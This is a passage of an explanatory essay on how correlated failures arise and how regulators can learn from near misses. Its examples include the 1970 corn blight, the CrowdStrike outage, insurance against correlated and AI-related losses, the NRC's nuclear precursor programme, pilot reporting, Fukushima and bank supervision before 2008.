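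**Spread from one unit to another.** One failure causes the next, as when a fire jumps between buildings or a bankrupt firm leaves its suppliers unpaid. Detecting this requires data on the links between units and the order of past failures, because spread follows the links, while a shared shock hits many units at about the same time. If each failure causes $R$ further failures on average, and $R$ is below 1, a single failure leads to an average total of $1/(1-R)$ failures, counting the first. That is two failures when $R$ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. When $R$ is above 1, a chain can keep growing until no units are left to fail. A regulator who sees small incidents setting off longer chains therefore has a warning well before a large chain occurs.

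Plans that are sensible individually can fail together if they all depend on the same limited supply. Fifty hospitals in a region might each plan to rent an emergency generator in a long power cut, all from the same company, which owns eight. If earlier power cuts were local, no past incident would reveal the problem. To find it, someone has to collect the plans, add up what they would demand at the same moment and compare the total with what is available. The same goes for investors who would all sell when the price reached the same level.

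The remedy depends on the mechanism that makes the failures happen together. Firebreaks between buildings don't fix a faulty sprinkler valve installed in all of them. Disasters often combine several mechanisms, as the corn blight of 1970 did.

### The 1970 corn blight

Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing two parent lines, so the seed company has to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to pull off the tassels, which produce the pollen. From the early 1960s, companies increasingly used mother plants that had Texas male-sterile cytoplasm and so produced no working pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and corn inherits it from the mother, so the trait passed into the seed that farmers planted. Bauer, in *The Corn Blight Problem*, estimates that 85% to 90% of the corn grown in the United States in 1970 had this cytoplasm.

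The trait also made corn highly susceptible to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor disease in the country. It spread through Florida and other southeastern states between February and June 1970, and wind carried its spores north to Minnesota and Ontario by late August. On 1 July forecasters expected a national yield of 83.1 bushels an acre, but the December estimate was 71.7, or 14% less. Drought caused part of the shortfall, and Bauer warns that the loss from blight alone is hard to estimate. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) puts the cost at $1 billion in 1970 dollars.

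So the fields shared a component, the cytoplasm, and the disease spread from one field to another. They also shared an outside condition, the warm, damp weather that the fungus needs. Bauer argues that the epidemic required a susceptible crop, a virulent fungus and suitable weather together. Events the following year support this argument. The fungus survived the winter and farmers still planted a lot of susceptible corn, but a cool, dry spell from mid-July held the disease back, and the country had its highest corn yields on record.

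The breeding lines used for American corn differed in many ways but mostly had the same cytoplasm, a danger that counting varieties would not have revealed. According to the National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity*, six breeding lines went into the hybrids on at least 71% of American corn land in 1969. Corn was about as concentrated as potatoes, where four varieties covered 72%, and much less concentrated than peas, where two covered 96%. The plant pathologist Art Hooker noticed the shared cytoplasm in the spring of 1970, before the disease reached most of the Corn Belt. Shike, in *When the Corn Died*, quotes his warning that despite the many breeding lines "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform".

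There had been earlier signs. Bruns dates the discovery of the new race to 1961, in the Philippines. UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes a Wisconsin trial before the epidemic in which two researchers planted corn lines that differed genetically only in their cytoplasm. The lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible to disease and the others were resistant. In 1969 scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa showed the same weakness to southern corn leaf blight. Hooker noticed symptoms that autumn, but the seed for 1970 was already in storage.

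Textbooks usually present the epidemic as a catastrophic mistake by breeders who ignored the dangers of uniformity. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that it was an unusually unlucky result of a sensible improvement in seed production. That seems a fair judgment of the decision to use the trait, since nobody could have foreseen every fungus that might evolve to attack it. It is less convincing as a defence of using the trait in almost the whole crop. If only 20% of the corn had carried it, the same bad luck would have hurt only some farmers, and anyone with the seed companies' sales figures could have calculated how much of the crop carried it.

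The National Academies recommend tracking three things to judge a crop's vulnerability: the area planted with each major variety, the evolution of pests and diseases, and how genetically uniform the major varieties are. All three can be tracked before a crop fails. But the data are hard to get because seed companies keep their sales figures and pedigrees private, and the Department of Agriculture had stopped collecting figures on the area planted with each variety by the time the Academies wrote.

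Trial and error did work once the blight had struck. Seed companies went back to other cytoplasm and hand detasselling, and by the 1972 planting season the problem was over. The country could withstand learning this way because it lost about a seventh of one crop for one year.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company frequently sends Falcon small files with new rules for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage of 19 July 2024 to a mismatch between one type of rule, which had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, and the program, which supplied only 20 values.

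For months this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it too was written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

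Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike's faulty file was live for 78 minutes. In that time it crashed about 8.5 million devices. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that this was under 1% of all Windows devices, yet the crashes caused major disruption at airlines and hospitals. Market share was therefore a bad measure of how much harm this shared component could cause by failing. Counting the airlines and hospitals that could not operate without it would have been more informative.

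CrowdStrike had already sent out several rules of the same type without trouble. Every machine received the same file, so each update was closer to one trial than to millions, and several clean updates put only a very loose upper bound on the chance of a crash. An analyst who counted every computer as a separate trial might have found the record very convincing, because by the rule of three, one clean update on 8.5 million machines gives an upper bound of about 1 in 2.8 million. But none of the earlier rules used the 21st field, so even those few trials did not test the fault that later caused the crashes.

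CrowdStrike has since added the missing checks and introduced staged release, which exposes a small part of the population first and expands only if no serious fault appears. Staged release would very probably have contained the July fault, which crashed computers soon after they received the file, but it makes customers in later stages wait longer for protection against new attacks. It would also have done little about the corn blight. Texas cytoplasm spread over several years without obvious trouble, and a small first planting would have looked fine too, because the fungus that could exploit it had not yet arrived.

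### Why pooling fails for insurers

An insurer makes individual losses predictable by pooling many of them. If losses are independent, the capital it needs per policy beyond the premiums that cover expected claims falls towards zero as it sells more policies. Jaffee summarises this result in *Commentary* and contrasts it with correlated losses, for which the insurer needs some capital per policy however many it sells.

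The reason is the formula for effective sample size. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss on one policy, the standard deviation of the average loss over $n$ policies is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With $\rho = 0$ this shrinks towards zero, but with a positive $\rho$ it levels off at $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$. Suppose each policy has a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim, so expected claims are $1,000 per policy, and the insurer wants enough capital to cover three standard deviations. With a million independent policies, it needs about $30 per policy. With $\rho = 0.01$, it needs about $3,000, and selling another million policies will barely reduce that.

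Correlation can also lead insurers to charge too little. Suppose an insurer covers each of the 100 units with the shared shock for $1 million. The fair premium for all 100 together is $1 million a year, but claims in ordinary years average only about $200,000. A rival with ten ordinary years of data could charge $400,000 for the same cover and appear to make a healthy profit. When the shock came, claims would be around $40 million.

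Insurers can pass some of the risk to other insurers. A company exposed to earthquakes in California can swap part of its risk with one exposed to hurricanes in Florida, which works because an earthquake does not cause a hurricane. Swapping works badly when both companies' customers depend on the same thing. If two insurers have 1,000 policies each, and every pair of policies has a correlation of 0.01, the insurers' yearly losses have a correlation of 0.91.

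Insurers could also save up for the catastrophe. According to an SMU summary of work by Jaffee and Russell, they have little incentive to do so because they cannot earmark the money for catastrophe claims. Insurers often stop offering the cover instead. According to the same summary, California required companies that sold home insurance to offer catastrophe cover as well, so they had to either take on the risk or leave the market.

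Insurers have begun to treat AI in a similar way. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes companies preparing to exclude some or all uses of AI from business liability policies. In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's faulty AI agent, but not a failure at a supplier that caused a thousand losses at once. Kalinich also co-wrote a 2026 report with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes the report's scenario of a severe event with about $100 billion in direct losses, which is an illustration, not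 a forecast.

### When regulation through insurance could still work

Some economists and lawyers want insurers to act as private regulators. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers, charge the careless ones more and refuse the worst. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because people tend to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Trout, who works at AIUC, thinks insurers have the most scope to achieve this with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the firm's customers.

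Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm can't lose more than it's worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year. That gives it a financial reason to spend only a tenth as much on prevention as it should. If the law required it to insure against the full $100 billion, the premium would reflect all of the expected harm, and the firm could lower that premium by becoming safer.

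Trout expects that the market on its own will not provide such cover to the leading AI developers. He proposes a law requiring them to insure against catastrophic risks only, with a single specialised insurer covering a few large developers. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures, so each would have a stake in how carefully the others behaved. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer that it owns itself. Having one insurer would also prevent insurers from competing for business through lower prices and laxer inspections, as critics of regulation through insurance have documented in other markets.

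This could work without pooling, because the insurer would make its money by preventing the loss. But an insurer with $20 billion of capital that promises to pay $100 billion can lose at most $20 billion, so it has the same problem as the firm it insures. It also has to set a premium without past losses to base it on, so it needs inspections and engineering tests just as a public regulator would. The scheme is most promising for losses too large for one developer to pay but within what the insurer could pay. For larger losses, the threat of having to pay gives the insurer no extra reason to be careful.

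### How a uniform rule can create correlation

A safety rule can make many actors respond alike. The Warwick Commission's *Macro-Prudential and Micro-Prudential Regulation* describes how this happens in finance. Supervisors tell each bank to sell assets that have become too risky, which is sensible advice for a single bank. But when an asset that many banks hold becomes riskier, they all have to sell it at once and its price collapses. The banks are then short of capital, so they sell other assets, including ones they had bought because the prices used to move independently. Those prices fall too, the measured risk rises, and the rule requires more selling. The Commission finds this spiral in several crises, from the stock market crash of 1987 to the bank failures of 2008.

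The Commission thinks extending the same rules to insurers and investment funds can make things worse, because an institution with long-term funding could otherwise wait out the panic and buy. Publishing a safety test can also create correlation. From 2004, American rules required credit rating agencies to disclose their methods, and banks used the disclosures to design complex securities that barely qualified for the rating they wanted. Any error in the rating method then affected all of these securities. Those with a middling BBB rating had a 58% chance of keeping it throughout 2008, compared with 88% for an ordinary single borrower.

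Regulators can set common standards without requiring a common design. A rule that every car must stop within a certain distance lets manufacturers use different brakes, whereas a rule that named one brake would put any flaw in that brake into every car. The drawback of specifying only the result is that inspectors must test many designs.

Diversity also has a drawback, because it can mean using less reliable suppliers. Suppose 100 hospitals can either all use the best software supplier, whose system fails once in 50 years, or split equally among ten suppliers whose systems each fail independently once in 25 years. With one supplier, there are two hospital outages a year on average, but all 100 hospitals go down together once every 50 years. With ten suppliers, there are four outages a year on average, but half or more of the hospitals would be hit in the same year only about once in 46,000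 years. Diversity is therefore worth having if an outage does more than twice as much harm when every other hospital is down as when most are still working. That is plausible for emergency care, where patients need somewhere else to go, but much less so for payroll.

With ten suppliers, each system also gets only a tenth of the operating experience, so ordinary faults take longer to find. Diversity can raise the risk when a single failure is enough to cause the disaster. If an attacker can steal every patient's records by breaking into any one hospital, ten different systems give the attacker ten chances to find a way in.

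Farmers and breeders face similar trade-offs. The National Academies attribute about half of the growth in American yields of four major crops over several decades to better varieties. Breeders achieved much of that improvement by crossing the best lines with each other, which tends to make crops more uniform. Planting a mixture of varieties in one field can slow a disease, and in some trials mixtures yielded at least as much as the separate varieties, but they are a problem for processors that need uniform grain. Diversity also has to include differences in susceptibility to the disease. American chestnut trees were genetically varied, but a fungus wiped out nearly all of them because they shared a susceptibility to it.

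A cheaper option is to use one design widely and keep others in reserve. In 1971 seed companies had enough resistant or partly resistant seed to plant about half the American corn crop. Without it, farmers would have had to replant almost the whole crop with corn they knew was susceptible.

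## Learning from near misses

When a hazard causes too few accidents for statistical analysis, investigators can still learn much from each event, including near misses. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations can do this when "history is not generous with experience". Investigators can study one event in far more depth than anyone would study one car crash out of thousands, recording what each instrument displayed, what each person believed and which decisions almost went the other way. They can also simulate experience by working out what nearly happened instead.

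Suppose two airliners pass 50 feet apart in cloud. An analyst who counts only deaths would record zero, the same as if the planes had passed five miles apart. The analyst could learn more from the near miss by estimating how often such an encounter would end in a collision.

The danger is that people can imagine almost any history they like. March and colleagues accept that these methods may produce neither agreement nor valid knowledge, and that the two can conflict. An organisation needs a shared account of an event before it can act, but that account may be wrong. The American nuclear industry has the best-developed answer to this problem. It calculates the histories that nearly happened, using fixed rules and outside review.

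### Three Mile Island and the precursor programme

A precursor is a near miss or fault that forms part of a known path to a larger accident. For a nuclear reactor, that accident is core damage. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the reactor has shut down, so pumps must go on cooling it for days. If the cooling stops for long enough, the fuel melts.

In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, a government project, tried to calculate the probability of such an accident by mapping the sequences of failures that could lead to it. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis criticised parts of the study in September 1978 but wanted more of this kind of analysis. The group told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make more use of operating data and to analyse important precursors in the same way when they appeared, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary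 Description* (2024).

Six months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to release pressure, then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut while cooling water poured out for more than two hours. They also saw a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, so they concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing what it had lost. About half the core melted. Little radioactive material escaped, and nobody was injured.

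An official inquiry into the accident, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, concluded that the NRC and the power companies had to evaluate operating experience systematically across the whole industry. The NRC then set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, whose analysts also reviewed events as far back as 1969.

### From a plant report to a probability

American plants must report certain faults and shutdowns to the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports against criteria such as a loss of grid power or the failure of a safety system, and drops about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst examines the rest and can dismiss some events with a quick calculation that uses pessimistic assumptions. For the others, the analyst adjusts a computer model of that plant to match what happened and calculates the probability of core damage given what had already failed. A second analyst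 checks the work, and since 2024 the company that runs the plant has had 30 days to comment on every precursor.

A much simplified plant shows how the calculation works. A storm cuts the plant off from the grid. It has two diesel generators, each with a 3% chance of failing when needed, and if both fail, the crew still has a 90% chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. One generator fails during the storm and the other works. The score for this event is

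$$1 \times 0.03 \times 0.10 = 0.003$$

Analysts assign a failure probability of 1 to the generator that failed and keep the usual 3% for the one that worked. If they assigned zero to everything that worked, every event without a meltdown would score zero. Had both generators worked, the storm would have scored $0.03 \times 0.03 \times 0.10$, or 0.00009.

Analysts treat a fault differently if nothing tested it. Suppose a generator fails a routine test, and engineers find that it would not have worked at any time in the past three months. If the plant loses grid power once in 25 years on average, there was about a 1% chance of losing it in those three months. The fault therefore raised the probability of core damage by

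$$0.01 \times (0.003 - 0.00009) \approx 0.00003$$

The same broken generator scores a hundred times lower here than in the storm. The NRC sorts the results into overlapping classes:

| Class | Minimum score | Events in 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | 1 in 1,000,000 | 74 |
| Important precursor | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Significant precursor | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |

The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. The lowest threshold for counting an event as a precursor varies between plants. For events such as shutdowns, the NRC raises it above one in a million at plants where a standard loss of cooling equipment would already score higher than that. In March 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford, in Louisiana, burned for 41 minutes and caused an automatic shutdown. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives it a score of 6 in a million, which does not count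 because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million. A loss of grid power at South Texas that July scored 4 in a million and does count. Precursor counts are therefore a rough way to compare plants.

### Ten years of precursors

For 2024 the programme reviewed 165 reports, analysed 24 of them and found nine precursors. A tenth, a failed diesel generator at Waterford, came from an inspection and had no plant report. Six of the ten involved faults in diesel generators or their supporting equipment. Two of those six came from a single broken part at Susquehanna, in Pennsylvania, which affected both of the plant's reactors. The NRC counts precursors separately for each reactor.

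The 74 precursors in 2015–2024 were the fewest for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk from all 74, so the fat-tailed pattern also appears among events that harmed nobody. Judging safety by the number of precursors therefore gives most of the weight to the other 72, which together carry about a third of the risk.

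The NRC found no statistically significant rise in precursors over the decade, and takes this as a sign that its oversight remains effective. The data are somewhat sparse for that conclusion. If the true rate had jumped by 50% halfway through the decade, a comparison of the two halves would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting it. There were only two important precursors, too few to show a trend in the events that matter most. Faults in diesel generators caused 16 precursors in the last three years of the period, which ties the programme's three-year record, but this increase is not statistically significant either. Still, an accident count for the same decade would have been zero throughout, and would have given no reason to look at the generators.

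The number of recorded precursors also depends on how hard people look for them. Inspections identified about half of those recorded in the past decade. In 2026 NRC staff recommended revisions to the basic inspection programme after reviewing what each inspection finds and what might go wrong without it. If the revisions lead to fewer inspections, the recorded number could fall even if nothing changes in the plants.

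The NRC listed no abnormal occurrences at commercial nuclear plants in fiscal 2025. Any significant precursor, the top class, would have been listed as one, so there were none that year either. Lesser faults can still have consequences. Five reactors ended 2025 in the second of the NRC's five performance categories, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). Reactors in the second category get an extra inspection, and those in the fifth are shut down. One of the five was Hope Creek, in New Jersey, whose operator had failed to find and fix water leaking into the oil system of a diesel generator. The regulator therefore had to act on a fault that harmed nobody, without anyone having to persuade it that the fault was serious.

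### What a ranking would have missed in 1979

The programme lists 57 significant precursors since 1969, 36 of them before Three Mile Island and the latest in 2002. The highest-scoring is the March 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, in Alabama, for which the NRC puts the chance of core damage at 0.4. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the cables. The fire disabled all of the first reactor's emergency cooling systems, and operators kept the core cool with pumps meant for other jobs.

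Rancho Seco, in California, comes second with 0.3. In March 1978 the power supply to some of its instruments failed and the reactor shut down. The faulty instruments indicated that a steam generator held enough water, so the operators were slow to add more, and the generator boiled dry.

The sum of the scores is the number of core-damage accidents to expect from a set of events like these. For the 36 events before Three Mile Island, it is about 0.96, nearly three-quarters of it from Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco. Between the start of the list and Three Mile Island, American reactors ran for roughly 400 reactor-years without a core-damage accident. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a rate as high as about one accident in 130 reactor-years. The rate estimated from the precursors is about one in 400, or an accident every six years or so with some 70 reactors in operation.

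This is a lot to learn from a record with no accidents, though the match with the one accident that followed is partly luck. The NRC says the simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have overestimated the risk of some events. It also thinks the early screening missed many faults that would count today. More important, analysts calculated all these scores after the accident, so nobody had the list in early 1979.

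If somebody had, it might not have helped much with the fault that led to the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. The operators misread the rising water level in the pressuriser and cut off the emergency water, as the crew at Three Mile Island would do 18 months later. At Davis-Besse the reactor was at low power, and somebody worked out within about 20 minutes that the valve was open. The event has a score of 0.001, the lowest that qualifies as significant. Of the 36 events before Three Mile Island, 29 score higher and the other six share its score, so a regulator following up only the ten worst would have missed it.

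The score measures how close one event came to disaster at one plant, not how likely the same mistake is to recur elsewhere in worse conditions. In a similar but smaller case from 2024, an operator at Watts Bar, in Tennessee, closed a valve on one cooling system while its twin was out of service for maintenance, and reopened it four minutes later. The NRC rated the lapse as very low risk, which is right for four minutes, but the confusion behind it could as easily have lasted an hour.

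Ranking would have helped somewhat. Rancho Seco, near the top of the list, would have drawn attention to operators being misled by their instruments, which was half of what went wrong at Three Mile Island. Sorting by design would have helped more, because the same company, Babcock & Wilcox, had supplied the reactors at Davis-Besse, Rancho Seco and Three Mile Island. Two of its engineers understood what had happened at Davis-Besse and wrote memos urging the company to tell operators not to cut off the emergency water too soon. No such warning had reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

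After the accident, operators at other plants applied the lesson. In February 1980 a relief valve stuck open at Crystal River, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, in Florida, and most of the relevant instruments failed or became unreliable. The operator decided that he didn't know enough to justify stopping the emergency water, so he left it on. About 43,000 gallons of reactor water spilled onto the floor of the containment building, but the core was undamaged. Valves also stuck at Davis-Besse in 1985 and at Turkey Point, in Florida, in 1986, and each time the crew closed a backup valve. This supports learning by trial and error, but plants could have learned the same lesson from the earlier near miss at Davis-Besse, and it spread only after a core had melted.

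### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

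The Federal Aviation Administration responded with a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the collection of reports in 1976 and removes the names. AOPA's *It's a jungle out there*, from an association of private pilots, explains that pilots who report are protected from action against their licences if they meet certain conditions, such as reporting promptly and not having broken the rule deliberately. The system addresses the fear of blame that stops so many organisations from learning.

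AOPA notes that midair collisions happen only a few times a year, but the NASA reports contain a disturbing number of close calls. A change in risk can be detected sooner when there are more events to count. Suppose the risk of an airline accident rose from one in three million flights to one in two million. With ten million flights a year, detecting this reliably from accidents would take about nine years. If there were 100 near misses for every accident, and they rose in proportion, detecting it from near misses would take about a month.

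That calculation needs complete counts, which a voluntary system cannot provide. Pilots choose whether to report, and one who has just broken a rule has a stronger reason to do so than one who has seen something worrying. If reports double, flying may have become more dangerous, or more pilots may have learned of the legal protection. The FDA has the same problem with reports of side effects. NASA's system is good at discovering hazards, such as a confusing clearance or two airports with similar runways, but poor at measuring how common they are. The NRC can estimate risk because it oversees fewer than a hundred reactors, compels their operators to report and has a model of each reactor. Operators are less candid with the NRC, however, because it can also punish them.

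### When people take a near miss as proof of safety

March and colleagues saw that a near miss can support opposite conclusions. When a pilot avoids a collision, one colleague may decide that collisions are a real threat and another that pilots can be trusted to avoid them. *When is a near miss not a near miss?* (Haskins, 2016) contains both views on one web page. Haskins, a manager at the British air traffic service NATS, responds to newspaper headlines about near disasters by reminding readers that flying is incredibly safe. Replying to a reader's comment, he adds, without contradicting this, that private pilots straying into controlled airspace are the biggest risk to the service's operation and that such cases are increasing.

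Some arithmetic helps to decide which conclusion a near miss supports. The yearly risk of an accident is the number of dangerous situations per year multiplied by the chance that one of them ends in an accident. An analyst has seen one dangerous situation in ten years at one site and knows of ten at similar sites, one of which ended in an accident. She estimates the risk as $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1% a year. The site then has three near misses in a single year. Four situations in eleven years give a rate of 0.36 a year, while one accident in 13 situations lowers the chance of an accident in each to 7.7%. Her estimate of the yearly risk therefore rises to 2.8%, even though none of the near misses ended in an accident.

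Now suppose she already knew, from a long record, that the site has three dangerous situations a year. Another three would not change her estimate of how often they arise, but because none ended badly, she would lower her estimate of the risk from 30% a year to 23%. So near misses should worry people when they are more frequent than expected, and can be mildly reassuring otherwise.

A near miss is even mildly reassuring only if something dependable prevented the accident. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics makes this distinction in its figures on near midair collisions in the United States. In the most serious class, the aircraft missed each other by chance, usually by less than 100 feet, so a long run of these cases is evidence only of luck. In the next class, the aircraft would probably have collided if neither pilot had acted, so a long run is some evidence that pilots see each other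 in time.

NASA, which ran the pilots' system well, misread its own near misses in the space shuttle programme. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. Tests had found that a seal failed only when the damage went three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. In 1986 a seal failed on the shuttle *Challenger*, and all seven astronauts died. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. The damage was a sign that the engineers did not understand what was happening, and they had no reason to expect it to stop at a third the next time.

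A precursor score makes this mistake harder to make, because it assigns a number to what could have happened, and a good outcome does not lower that number. People at a plant that has had 20 events with tiny scores may still come to treat the twentieth as routine. That is a reason to publish the analyses, as the NRC does, so that people outside the plant can judge them too.

### One flood and twelve generators

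Calculating a score requires a model of the path to the accident. Nuclear engineers have one because core damage nearly always comes from a loss of cooling, and they know roughly how often pumps and generators fail because plants test them often. Few other fields have both the model and the failure data. The blighted corn that appeared in scattered fields in 1969 was a precursor of the 1970 epidemic, but nobody could have calculated the probability of an epidemic, since that depended on how a fungus would spread through a crop it had never infected on such a scale.

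Even the NRC's models are incomplete. According to the NRC, analysts began to include earthquakes for all equipment faults only in 2018, and high winds in 2020. Most of the plant models still lack fires or floods that start inside the plant, although the worst event on the list, at Browns Ferry, was such a fire. Analysts estimate those risks from other studies, often without an exact figure.

The score is also very sensitive to common causes of failure. In the storm example, the second generator had a 3% chance of failing after the first had failed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that whatever stopped the first generator, such as bad fuel or a maintenance error, has stopped the second as well. The second generator's chance of failing is then $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.03$, or 12.7%, and the score rises from 0.003 to about 0.013.

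Precursors can reveal common causes of failure before they do harm. In February 1983, both of the switches that should have shut down the Salem reactor in New Jersey failed to open because the same part had jammed in each, and an operator had to shut the reactor down by hand. The same thing happened three days later. If each switch failed independently once in 1,000 attempts, both would fail together once in a million. Two double failures in three days refuted the assumption of independence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses cases like this to correct its models and looks for common causes, among other things.

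At Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, years of equipment tests gave no such warning. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the plant off from the grid, and its diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, which was 10 metres above sea level. The plant lost 12 of its 13 emergency generators because water reached the generators themselves, their switchgear or their cooling pumps. Three reactors melted down. If each generator had a 3% chance of failing and they failed independently, the chance of losing a given 12 would be about one in two billion billion. The 3% could have been accurate for ordinary faults. Better records of those faults would have improved that figure without measuring the risk that a tsunami would disable many generators at once.

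Geologists had found sand that a tsunami carried far inland on Japan's northeast coast in 869. In 2008 TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres. This was a hypothetical history of the kind March and colleagues recommend. The estimate was close to what happened three years later, but TEPCO's managers doubted its assumptions and asked for more study before building any defences.

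A near miss had already shown that one flood could disable several safeguards at once. In December 1999 a storm pushed water over the dykes at Blayais, a French nuclear plant on the Gironde estuary, and flooded rooms that held safety pumps for two of its reactors. Enough equipment kept working to cool both reactors, and France responded by strengthening flood defences at its other plants. But the NRC's programme covers only American events, and a Japanese company could easily regard a storm in an estuary as a French problem. Counting the pumps that survived would also have missed the lesson, since the others failed because of the shared flood and not because of individual faults. Other plants could use a map and a list of floor heights to check for the same weakness.

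## Stress-testing the financial system

A stress test is a calculation of how institutions or systems would fare in a specified severe scenario. A simple one compares the height of a possible flood with the height of a plant's generators, and it can be done before any flood happens. Bank supervisors have relied on stress tests since 2009, after a crisis of which earlier bank failures had given almost no warning.

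### What bank supervisors missed before 2008

A bank funds most of its lending with borrowed money, mainly deposits. The rest comes from capital, which is the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. Losses come out of capital first. A bank that has lost all its capital can no longer repay everyone it owes.

In 2006, 99% of insured American banks met the highest of the regulators' capital standards. The Federal Reserve Bulletin's *Profits and Balance Sheet Developments at U.S. Commercial Banks in 2006* (2007) reports that banks meeting this standard had held just under 100% of the industry's assets since 1997, and that on average they had about two percentage points to spare. The FDIC, the agency that insures deposits, reported the industry's sixth consecutive year of record earnings. Its chairman, Sheila Bair, thought banks were generally in a good position on capital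 but urged them to make sure their risk management was as good.

None of the roughly 8,700 insured banks failed in 2005 or 2006. Applied to those two years, the rule of three would put a bank's yearly chance of failure below about 1 in 5,800. In 2009, 140 banks failed, or about 1 in 60. The rule assumes independent trials, but these banks had all been through the same two good years.

Banks and investors in many countries had bought securities backed by American mortgages, assuming that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. Many had paid with loans that they had to renew every few days or weeks. When house prices began to fall, lenders stopped renewing the loans, and the owners of the securities had to sell them into a market with few buyers, which lowered the value of everyone else's. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Ten days later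 regulators closed Washington Mutual, which had $307 billion in assets and on paper still met the highest capital standard.

Unemployment in the United States reached 10% after the 2008 financial crisis. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), says in his speech *Deregulating in a Financial Boom* (2026) that the government spent about $650 billion directly on stabilising the banks, most of which it later recovered. He also cites an official estimate that a financial crisis costs a country between 20% and 60% of a year's output in the long run. For the United States in 2008, that would be $2.9 trillion to $8.7 trillion.

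### Crockett and Borio on joint failure

Eight years before Lehman failed, Andrew Crockett explained to bank supervisors why a financial system might be unsound even if each of its banks was sound. He ran the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. In *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, Crockett (2000) distinguished two aims of oversight. Microprudential, or firm-by-firm, oversight tries to stop each bank from failing, mainly to protect its depositors. Macroprudential, or system-wide, oversight tries to limit the cost to the economy when banks fail together.

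He compared banks to the securities in an investor's portfolio. A firm-by-firm supervisor worries equally about a loss on each security, while a system-wide supervisor worries about the loss on the whole portfolio. The system-wide supervisor can therefore let a small bank fail occasionally, but will demand more capital from a bank whose failure would do wide damage, and want to know which banks are likely to get into trouble together.

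Crockett's central argument concerned a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of each part is true of the whole. It is prudent for a bank to tighten its lending in a recession, but if every bank does so, more of their customers go bankrupt and each bank's existing loans get worse. Selling an asset whose price is falling is also prudent for one bank, but if every bank sells, the result is the spiral that the Warwick Commission later found in several crises. A supervisor would still be giving any one bank bad advice by telling it to act differently.

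Crockett's colleague Claudio Borio developed the argument in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation* (2003), which separates how risk is spread across firms at one moment from how total risk builds up over time. Across firms, he thinks shared exposures matter more than contagion. The failure of Barings, a British bank, in 1995 could have spread to other banks through unpaid debts, but the very expensive crises, such as those in Japan and the Nordic countries around 1990, came from many banks lending into the same boom.

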